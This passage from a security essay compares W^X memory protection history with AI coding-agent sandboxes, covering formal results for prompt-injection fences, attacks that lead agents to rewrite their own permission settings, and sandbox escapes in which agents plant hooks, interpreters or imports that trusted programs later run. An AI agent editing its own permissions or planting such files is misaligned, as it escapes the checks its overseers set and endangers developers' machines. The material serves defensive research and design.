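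leak in O(σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ leak in V(σ₁, σ₂)

An injection must not let the attacker distinguish anything they couldn't distinguish without one. The two agents start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but the attacker may send them different messages.

If an attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar" and Alice's assistant obeys, the assistant is still relatively secure, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. If an injection makes the assistant include a password reset code as well, it is no longer relatively secure, because a meeting request would not have produced the code.

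The idea comes from processor security. Modern processors predict which instructions they will need and run them early, and the Spectre attacks of 2018 exploited this to leak secrets. Researchers therefore called a program relatively secure if running instructions early leaked nothing that running them in order would not also leak.

Dongol's main result is about plan-then-execute agents with a *fence*, a gate that withdraws tools once the agent reads untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if the fence withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. This holds for every plan. It also holds however the model interprets the text, provided that each injection makes a single tool call and the times at which the model follows injections are fixed in advance. The result covers an attacker who sees the contents and order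 of messages but not their timing. The proof checker Isabelle verified the theorem, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

Several of the examples show how reasonable defences can fail. If a fence comes after the first untrusted read, an injected call can get through between the two. In a dual-model agent without labels, the quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer that the plan then sends. Labels stop this leak, although in Dongol's example they also stop the honest reply. They can still miss a leak if the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer and sends "1" from one branch and "0" from the other. Neither message contains private data, but which one is sent can depend on it. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this, and Dongol leaves whether it succeeds to future work.

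An agent can be judged secure without being useful. A gate that blocks every action is relatively secure, because the reference agent can't do anything either. Alice's assistant must send its reply after reading an email, so a fence that removed the sending tool would make the assistant safe but useless.

The basic definition also concerns which secrets an attacker can tell apart, not how much they learn at once. For example, an agent might tell anyone whether their guess at a secret number is right. If an injection makes it reveal the number outright, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could already tell any two numbers apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter definition that rejects this case, and the fence also satisfies it.

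Dongol excludes attacks in which an agent does harm without leaking anything. For example, if planted text changes a meeting time in the email to the boss, the attacker learns nothing. The same applies to a web agent that clicks "Buy Now" by mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover groups of agents or tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine run by the attacker. It assumes that a fresh session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text, which is not true of an agent that keeps notes between sessions.

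An agent whose model chooses each action as it goes has no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Most coding agents work this way. A developer could still restrict what such an agent can do, but if it lost shell access as soon as it read a stranger's bug report, it could no longer run the failing test.

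## Switching the protection off and exempting programs from it

Code reuse and data-only attacks work without disabling or triggering W^X. Sometimes an attacker has an easier option, because a program can switch the protection off for itself or is exempt from it. Both weaknesses come from how people administer the rule, so even a perfect no-execute bit doesn't help with either.

### Programs that can lift their own protection

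An attacker who controls a program's jumps can make it request that the operating system change its page permissions. In the first versions of DEP, a program could even turn off the protection for all its memory at once. Windows needed this option because some older libraries didn't work under DEP, and a program might load one long after it had started. But an attacker could use a little code reuse to turn DEP off the same way, then run injected code. Microsoft responded by adding a permanent setting that prevents a program from turning DEP off for as long as it runs.

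Permanent DEP still lets a program make individual pages executable, which PaX does not allow. OpenBSD 7.3, released in 2023, added a related protection that can mark a region of memory as immutable. The program can then no longer change the region's permissions, remove it or put something else in its place. OpenBSD does this automatically for most of the memory it sets up when a program starts, but normally not for memory that the program requests later.

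These protections all set a permission early, ideally before the program has read anything from outside, and then prevent it from being changed. New code can still get in by other routes. In *PAX_MPROTECT mechanism*, a summary of PaX's restrictions for developers considering them for the main Linux kernel, Kulikov (2011) named two such routes, mapping a file and starting another program.

### The dispute between PaX and Exec Shield

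PaX's restrictions broke Java and other programs. In November 2003, its author argued about this with Ingo Molnar, who had written Exec Shield, a rival set of Linux kernel changes. Molnar's reply, in Debian's *Re* (2003), quotes parts of the opposing argument.

PaX's author had broken these programs on purpose, to show that generating code at run time is "an important privilege that should be carefully managed". He also proposed a way to let them work. When a program requested memory, it would declare that the memory might later become executable, and it would then have to request the change explicitly. This would prevent programmers from breaking the policy by accident, but an attacker who controlled such a program could presumably make the same two requests.

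Molnar accepted that PaX improved security but thought its drawbacks were far too great. Molnar called the ability to write code and run it "one of the fundamental properties of any Linux user account", and thought removing it would drive away the programmers on whom Linux depended. Programs write and run scripts, compile code as they run and patch themselves, and Molnar saw nothing wrong with this. In Molnar's view, keeping data from running was a clear goal but restricting legitimate programming techniques was not, and a system that restricted them seemed to be turning into a "prison".

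Exec Shield therefore arranged memory safely when the kernel could choose the layout, but gave a program executable memory whenever the program requested it. PaX's author objected that somebody still had to decide which programs needed an exemption. Molnar replied that build tools could make that decision for the stack, leaving it executable whenever they found anything that might require it. Well below 10% of important programs and libraries lost the protection this way, and their developers could correct the marking in the source code.

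They also disagreed about PaX's method for older processors, which left each program only 1.5 gigabytes of address space. PaX's author answered that most users would never notice, since mainly databases and some scientific programs needed more. But the few programs that are exempted can be the ones that matter most, and Molnar thought it unacceptable to tell someone that "this box is pretty secure, except for your huge database server".

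Molnar won the argument over defaults, and eight years later Kulikov was still asking whether it made sense to propose PaX's restrictions for the main kernel. But Molnar had conceded that PaX might be right in the long run, and in 2013 Microsoft added much the same rule to Windows for programs that opted in.

### Why JIT compilers need an exemption

A web page's JavaScript arrives as text. A browser can interpret it, carrying out each step with the browser's own code, but this is slow. A JIT compiler translates the parts that run often into machine code, which the processor runs directly. Nobody can write or sign that machine code in advance because it depends on the page, so the compiler has to put new bytes into memory and run them, as an attacker does after a buffer overflow.

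Bone's *Code Loading and Security* gives the simpler example of a debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen point by overwriting one byte of its code. A JIT compiler can satisfy the weak rule but not the strong one, so under PaX an administrator has to exempt it or turn the restriction off for the whole machine. Some techniques for speeding up programs are easiest if the program can update its code while running it. This breaks even the weak rule, and neither PaX nor OpenBSD allows it.

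Some programs work without an exemption. Kulikov mentions ClamAV, a virus scanner that detects the restriction and falls back on an interpreter, but warns that other programs might not detect it.

### How exemptions spread

An exemption usually covers a whole process, so one component that generates code can remove the protection from everything else in that process. This happened in Firefox with Arbitrary Code Guard (ACG), Microsoft's name for the optional strong rule in Windows. The Mozilla engineer tjr, in *[meta] Deploy Arbitrary Code Guard (ACG) on Windows*, explains that Firefox's developers had enabled ACG in several of the browser's processes, but had to withdraw it from the one that decodes media because a decoder supplied by Microsoft turned out to contain a JIT compiler.

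Nobody established exactly when the decoder generated code, and a later test with two common formats ran without trouble. The developers didn't expect ACG to work in the graphics process either, because of video drivers. The processes that display web pages would need a separate process for the JIT compiler before they could use ACG. The task was still open eight years after tjr created it.

Microsoft (2017) described similar exceptions in Edge. The browser turned ACG off when it detected certain incompatible extensions, such as the input method editors that many people use to type Chinese or Japanese. It also enforced ACG only on 64-bit desktop machines, and normally only with a compatible graphics driver.

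OpenBSD requires two parties to agree to an exemption. Since version 6.0, released in 2016, a program can have memory that is both writable and executable only if its makers have marked it as needing such memory and it is stored on a part of the disk where the administrator allows the exemption. But the installer normally allows the exemption on the part that holds add-on software, including web browsers.

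### Edge's separate JIT process

Microsoft tried to block both ways of introducing new code into Edge while keeping the browser's JIT compiler. Code Integrity Guard stopped Edge from loading code from improperly signed files, and Arbitrary Code Guard (ACG) stopped it from creating or modifying executable code in memory. The JIT compiler couldn't work under ACG because it has to generate code in memory.

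Edge already handled web pages in sandboxed *content processes*, which an attacker would normally take over first. Microsoft moved the JIT compiler into another process with its own sandbox:

1. The content process receives JavaScript and asks the JIT process to compile part of it.
2. The JIT process produces machine code and maps it into the content process's memory.
3. The content process runs that code, but can't change it or map any code of its own making.

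This comes closer to propose-then-apply than any other design in the history of W^X. One process makes a request, another determines what becomes executable, and the operating system enforces the division. But the JIT process translates any script it receives without checking whether the script is harmful. It relies on the limits of JavaScript, which, for example, gives a web page no direct way to read the user's files.

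A correct translation can still contain data chosen by an attacker. Numbers in a script may end up inside the machine code, where a jump into the middle of an instruction could run them as code. *Constant blinding* disguises such numbers, and tjr thought that ACG would not be effective in Firefox without it.

The signing rule applied to one process at a time, so an attacker could have started a second process with weaker rules. Microsoft therefore stopped content processes from starting other processes. It also made the signing rule take effect as soon as Windows creates a content process, because unsigned libraries could previously load while the process was starting up.

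### What outside review found

Fratric (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, examined ACG and the JIT process. ACG generally worked, according to MacSurfer's *Windows 10 security*, but Fratric found several flaws in the JIT process. One flaw could cause the process to make memory executable after an attacker had filled it. Project Zero published that flaw in February 2018, after its 90-day deadline had passed without a fix from Microsoft. All the flaws had fixes by the time Fratric's full analysis appeared in May, although The Register's *Wanna break Microsoft's Edge browser?* (2018) reports that Fratric thought one of the fixes might be inadequate.

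Fratric expected any other browser that moved its JIT compiler into a separate process to have similar problems. This seems likely, because the JIT process must accept complicated requests from the content process it is supposed to restrict. An attacker who has taken over the content process can look for mistakes in how the JIT process handles those requests.

Fratric also found that a gap in Control Flow Guard, a form of control-flow integrity in Windows, weakened ACG and the signing rule. Microsoft had acknowledged that neither ACG nor the signing rule stops code reuse, and relied on Control Flow Guard to prevent it. But Control Flow Guard checked only calls to addresses looked up at run time, so it left function returns unprotected.

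The separate JIT process didn't last because it belonged to Chakra, Microsoft's own JavaScript engine, which was about to disappear from Edge by the time of SSTIC's *Pwning Browsers* (2019). Microsoft rebuilt the browser on Google's Chromium, whose JIT compiler runs in the same process as the web page. In 2022, Microsoft enabled ACG in the new Edge for sites in an "enhanced security mode", in which the JIT compiler is off (Microsoft, 2022).

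Few users seem to have missed the JIT compiler. According to PortSwigger's *Latest protections unveiled*, only 15% of those who turned the mode off complained that pages loaded slowly, while 29% reported that websites didn't work properly. Another 42% chose "other" and described problems with WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages that the mode did not yet support. These figures don't show how many people turned the mode off, but they suggest that slower JavaScript was a smaller obstacle than Microsoft's effort to preserve the compiler had implied.

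### Agents that can edit their own permissions

An agent's permissions are usually in a settings file, which may list the commands that run without approval and the servers the agent can use. If the agent can write to that file, its gate fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack of this kind on Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. A prompt injection led the agent to change its own settings, either by adding commands to its allowlist or by adding a server that the attacker controlled. Either change let unauthorised code run on the developer's machine. A gate that checked each command against the allowlist would have worked correctly and still approved the attacker's commands, because the agent had already added them to the list.

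In one respect this is worse than a program making its own memory executable. The program has to ask the operating system to change the page table, and PaX can refuse. Amp's agent could edit the equivalent of the page table directly. The paper recommends preventing the agent from changing security-critical settings and requiring a person's approval for any change, which is much the same fix as in memory protection.

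### Four agents compared

Pirch and colleagues tested this on four agents built on different principles. OpenClaw is designed to have the widest range of features. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation of the same idea, and Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container, a type of sandbox with its own set of files.

The researchers ran each agent in a virtual machine, which they restored to the same state before every test. They checked from the operating system's kernel whether a forbidden action had happened, instead of relying on the agent's own account. They tried 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

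| Agent | Could an attacker change its code? | Its settings? | Its logs? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Yes | Yes | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | No | Yes | Yes | 7 of the 12 that applied |
| Nanobot | No | No | No | 7 of the 15 that applied |
| NemoClaw | No | No | Yes | 11 of 16 |

In the attack on the settings, someone who was allowed to message the agent told it to rewrite its configuration file with the security measures turned off.

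OpenClaw and NemoClaw make the most useful comparison, because NemoClaw contains an unmodified OpenClaw. NVIDIA put the configuration in the container's image and prevented the agent from changing it, and the attacks on settings and code then failed. None of the four agents separates its file access controls from its input processing, so a dependable barrier has to come from outside the agent. IronClaw was designed for security, but small mistakes were enough to expose its settings.

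A more careful model would not have been enough. The researchers repeated the settings attack on IronClaw with three other models, including GPT-5.5, and it worked every time. GPT-5.5 did not carry out the same attack on OpenClaw, but the researchers had a limited budget and made little effort to adapt their prompts to it. The table may also make Nanobot look safer than it is with its default settings, because the researchers turned on its sandbox, as the project recommends.

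Protecting the settings file doesn't protect everything it refers to. Pirch and colleagues warn that an add-on may replace a trusted tool with another program of the same name, which changes what the agent's permissions allow without changing how they look. NemoClaw still permits this kind of substitution.

### What coding agents now put out of reach

Codex uses the operating system to protect its settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox lets Codex write to the project folder but makes three folders inside that folder read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's version history and Git settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, if they exist. The sandbox covers the commands Codex runs, so a script it writes and runs can't change those folders either.

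OpenAI began protecting `.codex` in preparation for letting projects carry their own Codex settings, according to OpenAI's *feat*, a note accompanying a change to the program. The protection initially worked only on macOS. Users can still remove it in two ways, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. A custom profile based on the standard one keeps `.codex` read-only unless the profile's author explicitly overrides this, and the full-access mode removes the sandbox altogether.

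Claude Code has a longer list of *protected paths*, which includes its own settings folder, `.claude`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes what happens when the agent tries to write to one. Claude Code asks the user in manual mode and sends the write to the judging model in auto mode. It refuses the write in a mode for unattended work that permits only pre-approved tools, and allows it in the mode that bypasses permissions. An ordinary rule in a settings file can't approve such a write in advance, but when asked, the user can let the agent edit its own settings for the rest of the session.

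These paths need protection because of where Claude Code stores approvals. Anthropic explains that when a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code normally adds a rule to a file in the project's `.claude` folder. That file works as an allowlist inside the workspace, much like the one the attack on Amp altered.

A project's own settings can't start a session in auto mode or in the mode that bypasses permissions, and asking the agent to change mode has no effect. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command. This addresses exemptions that build up over time, such as a rule a user added months earlier to get through one tedious task.

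Anthropic points out that Claude Code, rather than the model, enforces these permission rules. Its permission modes determine only whether an action needs approval. The sandbox, which is optional, limits what the action can reach while it runs. A test command may pass the approval check even if that check can't identify every file the test will change, but if the sandbox makes a folder read-only, the test can't change the files in it.

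Both companies also give administrators settings that users can't override. Anthropic's settings can disable the mode that bypasses permissions. OpenAI's settings can list the permission profiles that employees may choose, and Codex then refuses any other profile, including those that later versions add. These settings are coding agents' closest equivalent to DEP's "always on" setting. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company also uses centrally managed settings for its own staff's Codex.

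### Are coding agents the JIT compilers of this story?

Like a JIT compiler, a coding agent has to write code and run it to do its job. If nothing it wrote could run, the agent could edit the source file in the failing-test example but never find out whether the edit worked. Molnar's objection to PaX applies even more strongly here, because every coding agent would need an exemption, whereas the programs that PaX broke were exceptions.

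Agents are also harder to exempt safely than JIT compilers. A JIT compiler translates a script according to fixed rules, so a programmer can check whether the machine code correctly implements the script. An agent asked to "fix the failing test" could write countless different programs, and no rule determines which one is correct. An agent also can't test its work if it can't run its code, whereas turning off a JIT compiler mostly slows a script down, since an interpreter can still run it.

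An exemption for writing code doesn't have to cover everything the agent writes. A JIT compiler needs to produce machine code but doesn't need to edit the page table, and a coding agent rarely needs to change its own permissions to repair a program. A strict rule is therefore practical for permission settings, even though it would be unworkable for source code.

An exemption for source code can be limited to a particular place. The agent could be allowed to run whatever code it writes, but only in a sandbox, where that code has no more access than the agent's other commands and a gate controls what leaves. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex partly works this way. It downloads the software a project needs and uses any secret keys during a setup phase, then removes the keys before the agent starts, so code the agent writes can't steal them. By default, the agent also has no internet access, so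 its code can't directly send anything out.

The exemption can spread here too. If a container blocks the features that Codex's sandbox relies on, OpenAI advises users to run Codex in full-access mode and let the container provide the protection. But it warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

Edge's experience also shows a risk in the gate itself, which has to interpret requests from the agent it restrains. Claude Code reduces what an attacker can send to its judging model by withholding the results of tool calls. The judging model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, so text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. That text can still reach the agent and influence the actions that the judging model receives.

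A strict rule for settings also needs a complete list of the files that count as settings. Claude Code protects 10 folders and 37 files by name. Only a few of these hold Claude Code's own configuration. Most of the others belong to shells, code editors, package managers and build tools.

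## Files an agent writes that other programs later run

Claude Code protects files belonging to shells, code editors and build tools because these files, like the three in the failing-test example, take effect when another program uses them.

### Why a file is neither code nor data by itself

W^X needs only one check because only the processor runs instructions from memory, and it consults the page table each time. But many programs can read the same file and use it differently. A text editor displays a test file, a search tool looks for words in it, and a test runner executes it.

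Unix systems keep an execute permission for each file, but it only determines whether the operating system will start that file directly. Python just needs permission to read a script in order to run it, and the operating system can't distinguish this from an approved program opening a document. Every program that follows instructions in files therefore acts as its own processor, usually without anything like an NX bit. PaX's developers knew that code could still arrive in a file, and left that problem to access control systems.

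A file can also start to act as code without changing. Claude Code lets a project's settings define hooks, which are commands that run at certain moments in a session. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor, a competing product, also ran hooks from Claude Code's settings file. Cursor's agent could write that file, and Cursor then ran the commands without the approval users expect from a sandboxed agent. Anyone listing Cursor's dangerous files before it supported these hooks would have had no reason to include this one.

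### Who runs the file, when and with whose permissions

Files that later execute fall into four kinds, according to what makes them act:

| Kind of file | What sets it off | Who runs it | With whose permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and tests | Somebody builds the program or runs its tests | The developer, a build server, the agent and eventually the program's users | Those of whoever runs it |
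| Build and editor settings | A build starts, or somebody opens the project folder | The build tool or the editor | Those of the developer or the build server |
| Automation triggered by events | A commit, a new terminal window or the end of an agent's turn | Git, the shell or the agent's runtime | Usually the user's full access |
| Interpreters and libraries kept in the project | Another program needs them, or checks which version they are | The editor, the test runner or the finished program | Those of the program that selected them |

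Developers have a better chance to review some of these files than others before they take effect. A developer normally decides to run a test and could read it first. An editor setting may take effect when the developer opens a folder, and a hook runs as a side effect of another action.

People pay even less attention to interpreters. Many Python projects contain a *virtual environment*, a folder with the project's own Python interpreter and libraries. An editor may run that interpreter to check its version, so opening a project may run a program from it before the developer types anything.

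Anthropic leaves most project edits unchecked in auto mode because of version control. But version control helps little with the files that run with the least human involvement. Git doesn't track its own hooks, and developers usually tell it to ignore virtual environments. Codex's sandbox makes Git's folder read-only, but a virtual environment must stay writable for the agent to install libraries.

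The program that runs a file may also have access that the file's writer lacks. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) considers research software with some source files that the compiler may open but the agent may not. An agent that can edit the build recipe can still make the build print those files. Keeping them from the agent therefore also requires blocking its changes to the build files, including the build setting in the failing-test example.

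Claude Code's own sandbox has a similar gap. The sandbox covers only shell commands and is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, hooks and tool servers on the user's machine run outside it with the user's full access. Users can also exempt a tool that doesn't work in the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if the exempted tool acts on a file in the project, Claude can write that file and then have the tool run it outside the sandbox.

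### An import that somebody else completes

A coding agent can bring harmful code onto a machine without downloading it itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that must ask the user before it downloads a package. If planted text has taken over the agent, it can instead edit the source code to import a harmful package. The next build fails because the package is missing, and the developer may well install it to get the build working.

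The gate checked only the agent's downloads, so it did not check this one, which the developer made with their own permissions for what looked like a good reason. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a second version in which the agent writes a web request into the program instead of sending it. The request goes out when somebody runs the program, perhaps on a machine with unrestricted network access.

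Missing packages are routine, so an error about one is unlikely to raise suspicion. A model can also cause the same problem by accident, since models sometimes import packages that don't exist, and somebody could later publish one under that name. A gate could catch the simplest cases by comparing the imports in a change with the packages the project already uses. A web request hidden in reasonable code is much harder to find.

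### Seven findings in four coding agents

Pillar Security spent several months looking for ways out of coding agents' sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven findings in Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent didn't have to break the sandbox itself.

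They divide the boundary around an agent into three layers:

- **Direct execution:** what the agent's process can run.
- **Workspace writes:** which files the agent can create or change.
- **Host trust:** what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files.

A sandbox normally limits what an agent can execute directly and keeps its writes inside the workspace. On the host, trust in those files depends on programs such as editor extensions and Git, most of which predate agents. The makers of these programs assumed that a person had written the project's settings and that colleagues had reviewed them.

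The findings fall into four failure modes:

| Failure mode | Findings | What the control checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of forbidden operations that can't keep up with the operating system | One, in Antigravity | Whether an operation was on the list | Other system features that could run programs outside the sandbox |
| Project settings that act as code | Three in Cursor, one in Antigravity | Where the agent wrote, or what the file or folder was called | An editor or extension that would act on the file outside the sandbox |
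| Commands trusted by name | One, in Codex | The command's name | Its arguments and side effects |
| Privileged background services | One, affecting Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | What the agent's own process could do | What a service with more access would do on request |

Project settings account for more than half of the findings. They are the hardest to dismiss as ordinary bugs because the agent wrote files it was allowed to write, the editor used them as designed, and each design was defensible by itself. According to Techzine, the researchers concluded that a sandbox protects the machine only if all software outside it also treats the agent's files as untrusted.

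The makers mostly responded by fixing the flaws quickly. Cursor's makers fixed all three settings flaws, two of them in version 3.0.0. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirms that earlier versions could run hook commands from the workspace without dedicated approval. OpenAI fixed the Codex flaw and paid a reward for a high-severity bug. Pillar also lists the background-service flaw as fixed but doesn't say what changed in each of the three products.

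Google accepted both Antigravity reports but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws difficult to exploit. It said that for one of them, an attacker would need to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw. Pillar replied that working with a poisoned project is the everyday risk that these agents introduce.

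Google has a point about likelihood, because recent models resist most injections. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. But a sandbox is meant for the cases where the model fails to resist. If a maker rates a hole in the sandbox as minor because the model usually resists injections, the sandbox is no longer a second line of defence. Developers also regularly open strangers' projects, often just to review a proposed change.

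Anthropic's Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but it used to read the project's settings before asking. A hook in a stranger's project could therefore run before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic received three reports of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads or runs project settings.

Pillar sells a product that watches for handoffs between agents and other programs, so it benefits if companies worry about them. The fixes and the reward are good evidence that the flaws were real, but they don't show how often attackers use the flaws, and Cohen and colleagues give no figures on that.

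### What operating systems do about files

Operating systems have tried several ways to control which files can act as code. One is the Linux setting *noexec*, which an administrator can apply to a disk or folder. The kernel refuses to start programs stored there or map their contents as executable memory. If *noexec* covered every place a program can write, the program couldn't get around PaX's strong rule by writing code to a file and mapping that file as executable memory. But an interpreter stored elsewhere can still read a script from a *noexec* folder and run it.

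Windows labels files by origin instead. Since the 2004 update that introduced DEP, browsers and mail programs have attached a mark, called the *Mark of the Web*, to files from the internet, and Windows warns users before it runs a marked program. This early provenance label works only if the program that saves a file attaches the mark and the program that opens the file checks for it.

Office used to show a warning on documents containing macros, which are small programs, with a button to enable them. Attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to press it. In 2022 Microsoft changed the default so that Office on Windows uses the mark to block macros in files from the internet and no longer offers that button. Microsoft paused the change in July after complaints and resumed it later that month.

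This is close to what an agent's files need, since the program that would run the code first checks where the file came from. Microsoft could do it because it made both Windows and Office. Attackers responded by packing their documents in disc images and other containers, whose contents often lost the mark. A file that an agent writes on the user's own machine doesn't normally get a mark, even if all of its text derives from a web page.

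Linux addressed the interpreter problem in 2025 with a check called AT_EXECVE_CHECK. Before an interpreter runs a script, it can have the kernel check whether the system's rules would allow that file to run, without starting it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check*, the aim is to get the same result whether a user starts a script directly or hands it to an interpreter. A noexec folder could then block scripts as well as compiled programs.

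By default, interpreters are supposed to run the check but ignore its result, so that administrators can record what a stricter policy would have blocked. Administrators can then enforce the result for files, forbid commands that users type directly into an interpreter, or do both. The kernel developers made enforcement optional partly because many existing scripts lack execute permission, according to a patch description on Patchew. A browser's JavaScript engine may not need the check, since the browser's sandbox should already contain the engine.

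Linux kernel documentation also says that the restrictions make sense only with a consistent policy on what may run, such as "write xor execute". On a server, administrators can separate the people who write scripts from the programs that run them. On a developer's machine, though, the agent can usually make its own files executable, and the developer has to be able to run them. Every editor, build tool and test runner would also have to make the check, and their makers would have to decide which settings count as code.

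### Giving every program the agent's limits

Cohen and colleagues recommend applying the agent's own policy, where possible, to programs outside the sandbox when they act on the agent's files. For example, an editor extension could start the project's interpreter in the sandbox. If an agent had replaced the interpreter, the replacement could do only what the agent could already do. The agent therefore gains no extra access when another program runs a file it wrote, though that file can still damage the workspace.

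Sandboxing only the agent's commands doesn't achieve this. In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) ran 74 scripted attacks against several defences. In eight of them, the agent planted a file for another tool to use later, and a command sandbox modelled on those in current products stopped none of the eight. For some of these attacks, the test program stood in for the developer and ran the tool outside the sandbox after the agent had finished. Where this needed an interactive editor, Commey only checked that the harmful file was in place.

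The simplest way to apply the agent's limits to the programs that run its files is to put everything in one container or virtual machine. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in one, so that the boundary includes hooks and tool servers. The editor and the build tools would have to move inside as well. If a developer shares the project folder with the container but opens it in an editor outside, the editor will still act on the settings in that folder with the developer's full access.

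Anthropic ran into practical problems with Cowork, its agent for office work, which originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, nothing worked, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers out, partly because some of them had to reach other programs on the user's computer. Companies complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

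Some programs can't run under the agent's limits because they need more access. A release script may need the key that signs the finished product, and a build server may need passwords. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Anthropic gives figures for how many attacks through planted files a shared boundary would stop, so this repair makes sense in theory, but its effect hasn't been directly measured.

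### Denying by default

The Antigravity finding in the table concerned a sandbox that allowed everything it didn't specifically prohibit. Cohen and colleagues call such a profile "a list of things somebody remembered to block". If the makers of a sandbox that denies by default forget to allow something, a legitimate task fails, somebody notices, and they can add the permission.

The researchers who built *Flowsh*, a Microsoft project, measured what strictness costs. They gave an agent 17 tasks involving email, calendars and software projects, and the 89 command-line tasks of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench. Separately, they ran 19 attacks. They let the attacker dictate everything the model produced once the planted text reached it, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection. Eleven of the attacks tried to change a file that runs code later, and the other eight tried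 to send out private data. With nobody available to approve exceptions, the results were:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Email, calendar and software tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |
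| Flowsh, which labels files | 0% | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The strict sandbox was safe, but an agent that can't change files is useless for programming. Any practical design has to allow most writes inside the workspace, so denying by default works for commands, network access and the rest of the machine, but not for the project.

Commey's own system has to make this compromise. The agent can't start programs or read files directly. It must send every request to a small program called a broker, which runs programs in a sandbox that denies access by default. But the agent may write any file in the workspace that no rule mentions. The system stopped all eight attacks that planted a file, either by blocking them outright or by holding them for a person to review. Two of the full set of 74 attacks succeeded, both by disguising a secret and sending it to an approved server.

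The agent could complete 43 of 46 ordinary operations, but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. It couldn't create a virtual environment, run a build that started other programs, or use one common shortcut for committing changes. The first two are routine in software development, so losing them is a serious drawback. The delay was small, about 4 milliseconds for a minimal request. Commey used one small Python project and scripted requests rather than a working agent, so the share of real tasks that would fail could be quite different.

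### Asking before automation changes

A gate can treat files that trigger automation differently from ordinary source code. Cohen and colleagues want explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes one of these files. NVIDIA goes further and recommends blocking all writes to configuration files, wherever they are, because hooks and tool settings often run outside the sandbox.

Commey's default policy has 26 rules for passwords and for files that other tools run or follow. It held five of the eight planted files for human review and blocked the other three. It also required approval eight times across the 46 ordinary operations.

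Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Commey acknowledges that they cover only the tools the author knew about, so a tool that runs some other kind of file gets no protection until somebody adds a rule. Some programs also recognise a folder by the files inside it, so a rule that protects only the folder's usual name misses a folder with a different one. Commey's rules avoid this by looking for the files that make a folder executable, but whoever writes them must know how each tool recognises its folders.

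The standard sandbox in the *Flowsh* tests had a list of this kind, but one attack, which changed an editor's task settings, still got past the sandbox in all three of its runs. The list included those settings in the agent's working folder, so the attack may have used a copy elsewhere, but *Flowsh* doesn't explain what happened.

Requests for approval also use up people's attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. Claude Code's optional sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. People will probably read requests more carefully if an agent asks about little besides automation files, but Commey didn't study reviewers, and the number of prompts alone isn't enough to establish this.

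*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) argues that users and agents can't reliably tell from a command what it will do to files. Its file system, YoloFS, keeps snapshots so that both can inspect each command's changes and undo them. Undoing a change restores the file but doesn't reverse anything another program did after reading it.

Separate approval doesn't work for source code and tests because writing them is the agent's job. Commey concludes that when an agent edits a test or a build file, only a review of the change can determine whether it is safe, not a rule about the file's name or location. The failing-test example involves both kinds of file.

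### Labels that stay with a file

All the rules so far depend on a file's name or location. A provenance label instead records what influenced the file's contents. Cohen and colleagues want products to track whether a file came from the user, the original project or the agent. Pillar's own product records what an agent wrote and which program outside the sandbox read it. That helps an investigator after something has run, but Cohen and colleagues don't report how well it works.

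A label also has to stay attached when the file changes. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that models paraphrase and combine what they read, so labels can get lost. Treating everything derived from untrusted text as untrusted would be safer but could block much of an agent's useful work.

*Flowsh* takes the safer option. It replaces the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands, and handles each command in four steps:

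1. The command starts with a label that reflects everything the agent has read so far.
2. While the command runs, Flowsh records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and makes the label stricter if any of them is less trusted or more private.
3. Flowsh holds the command's file changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, it checks the label against a rule for each changed file. Git hooks, for example, accept changes only from trusted commands.
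4. If the rules or the user allow the changes, Flowsh applies them and stores the label with each file, where later commands and sessions can find it.

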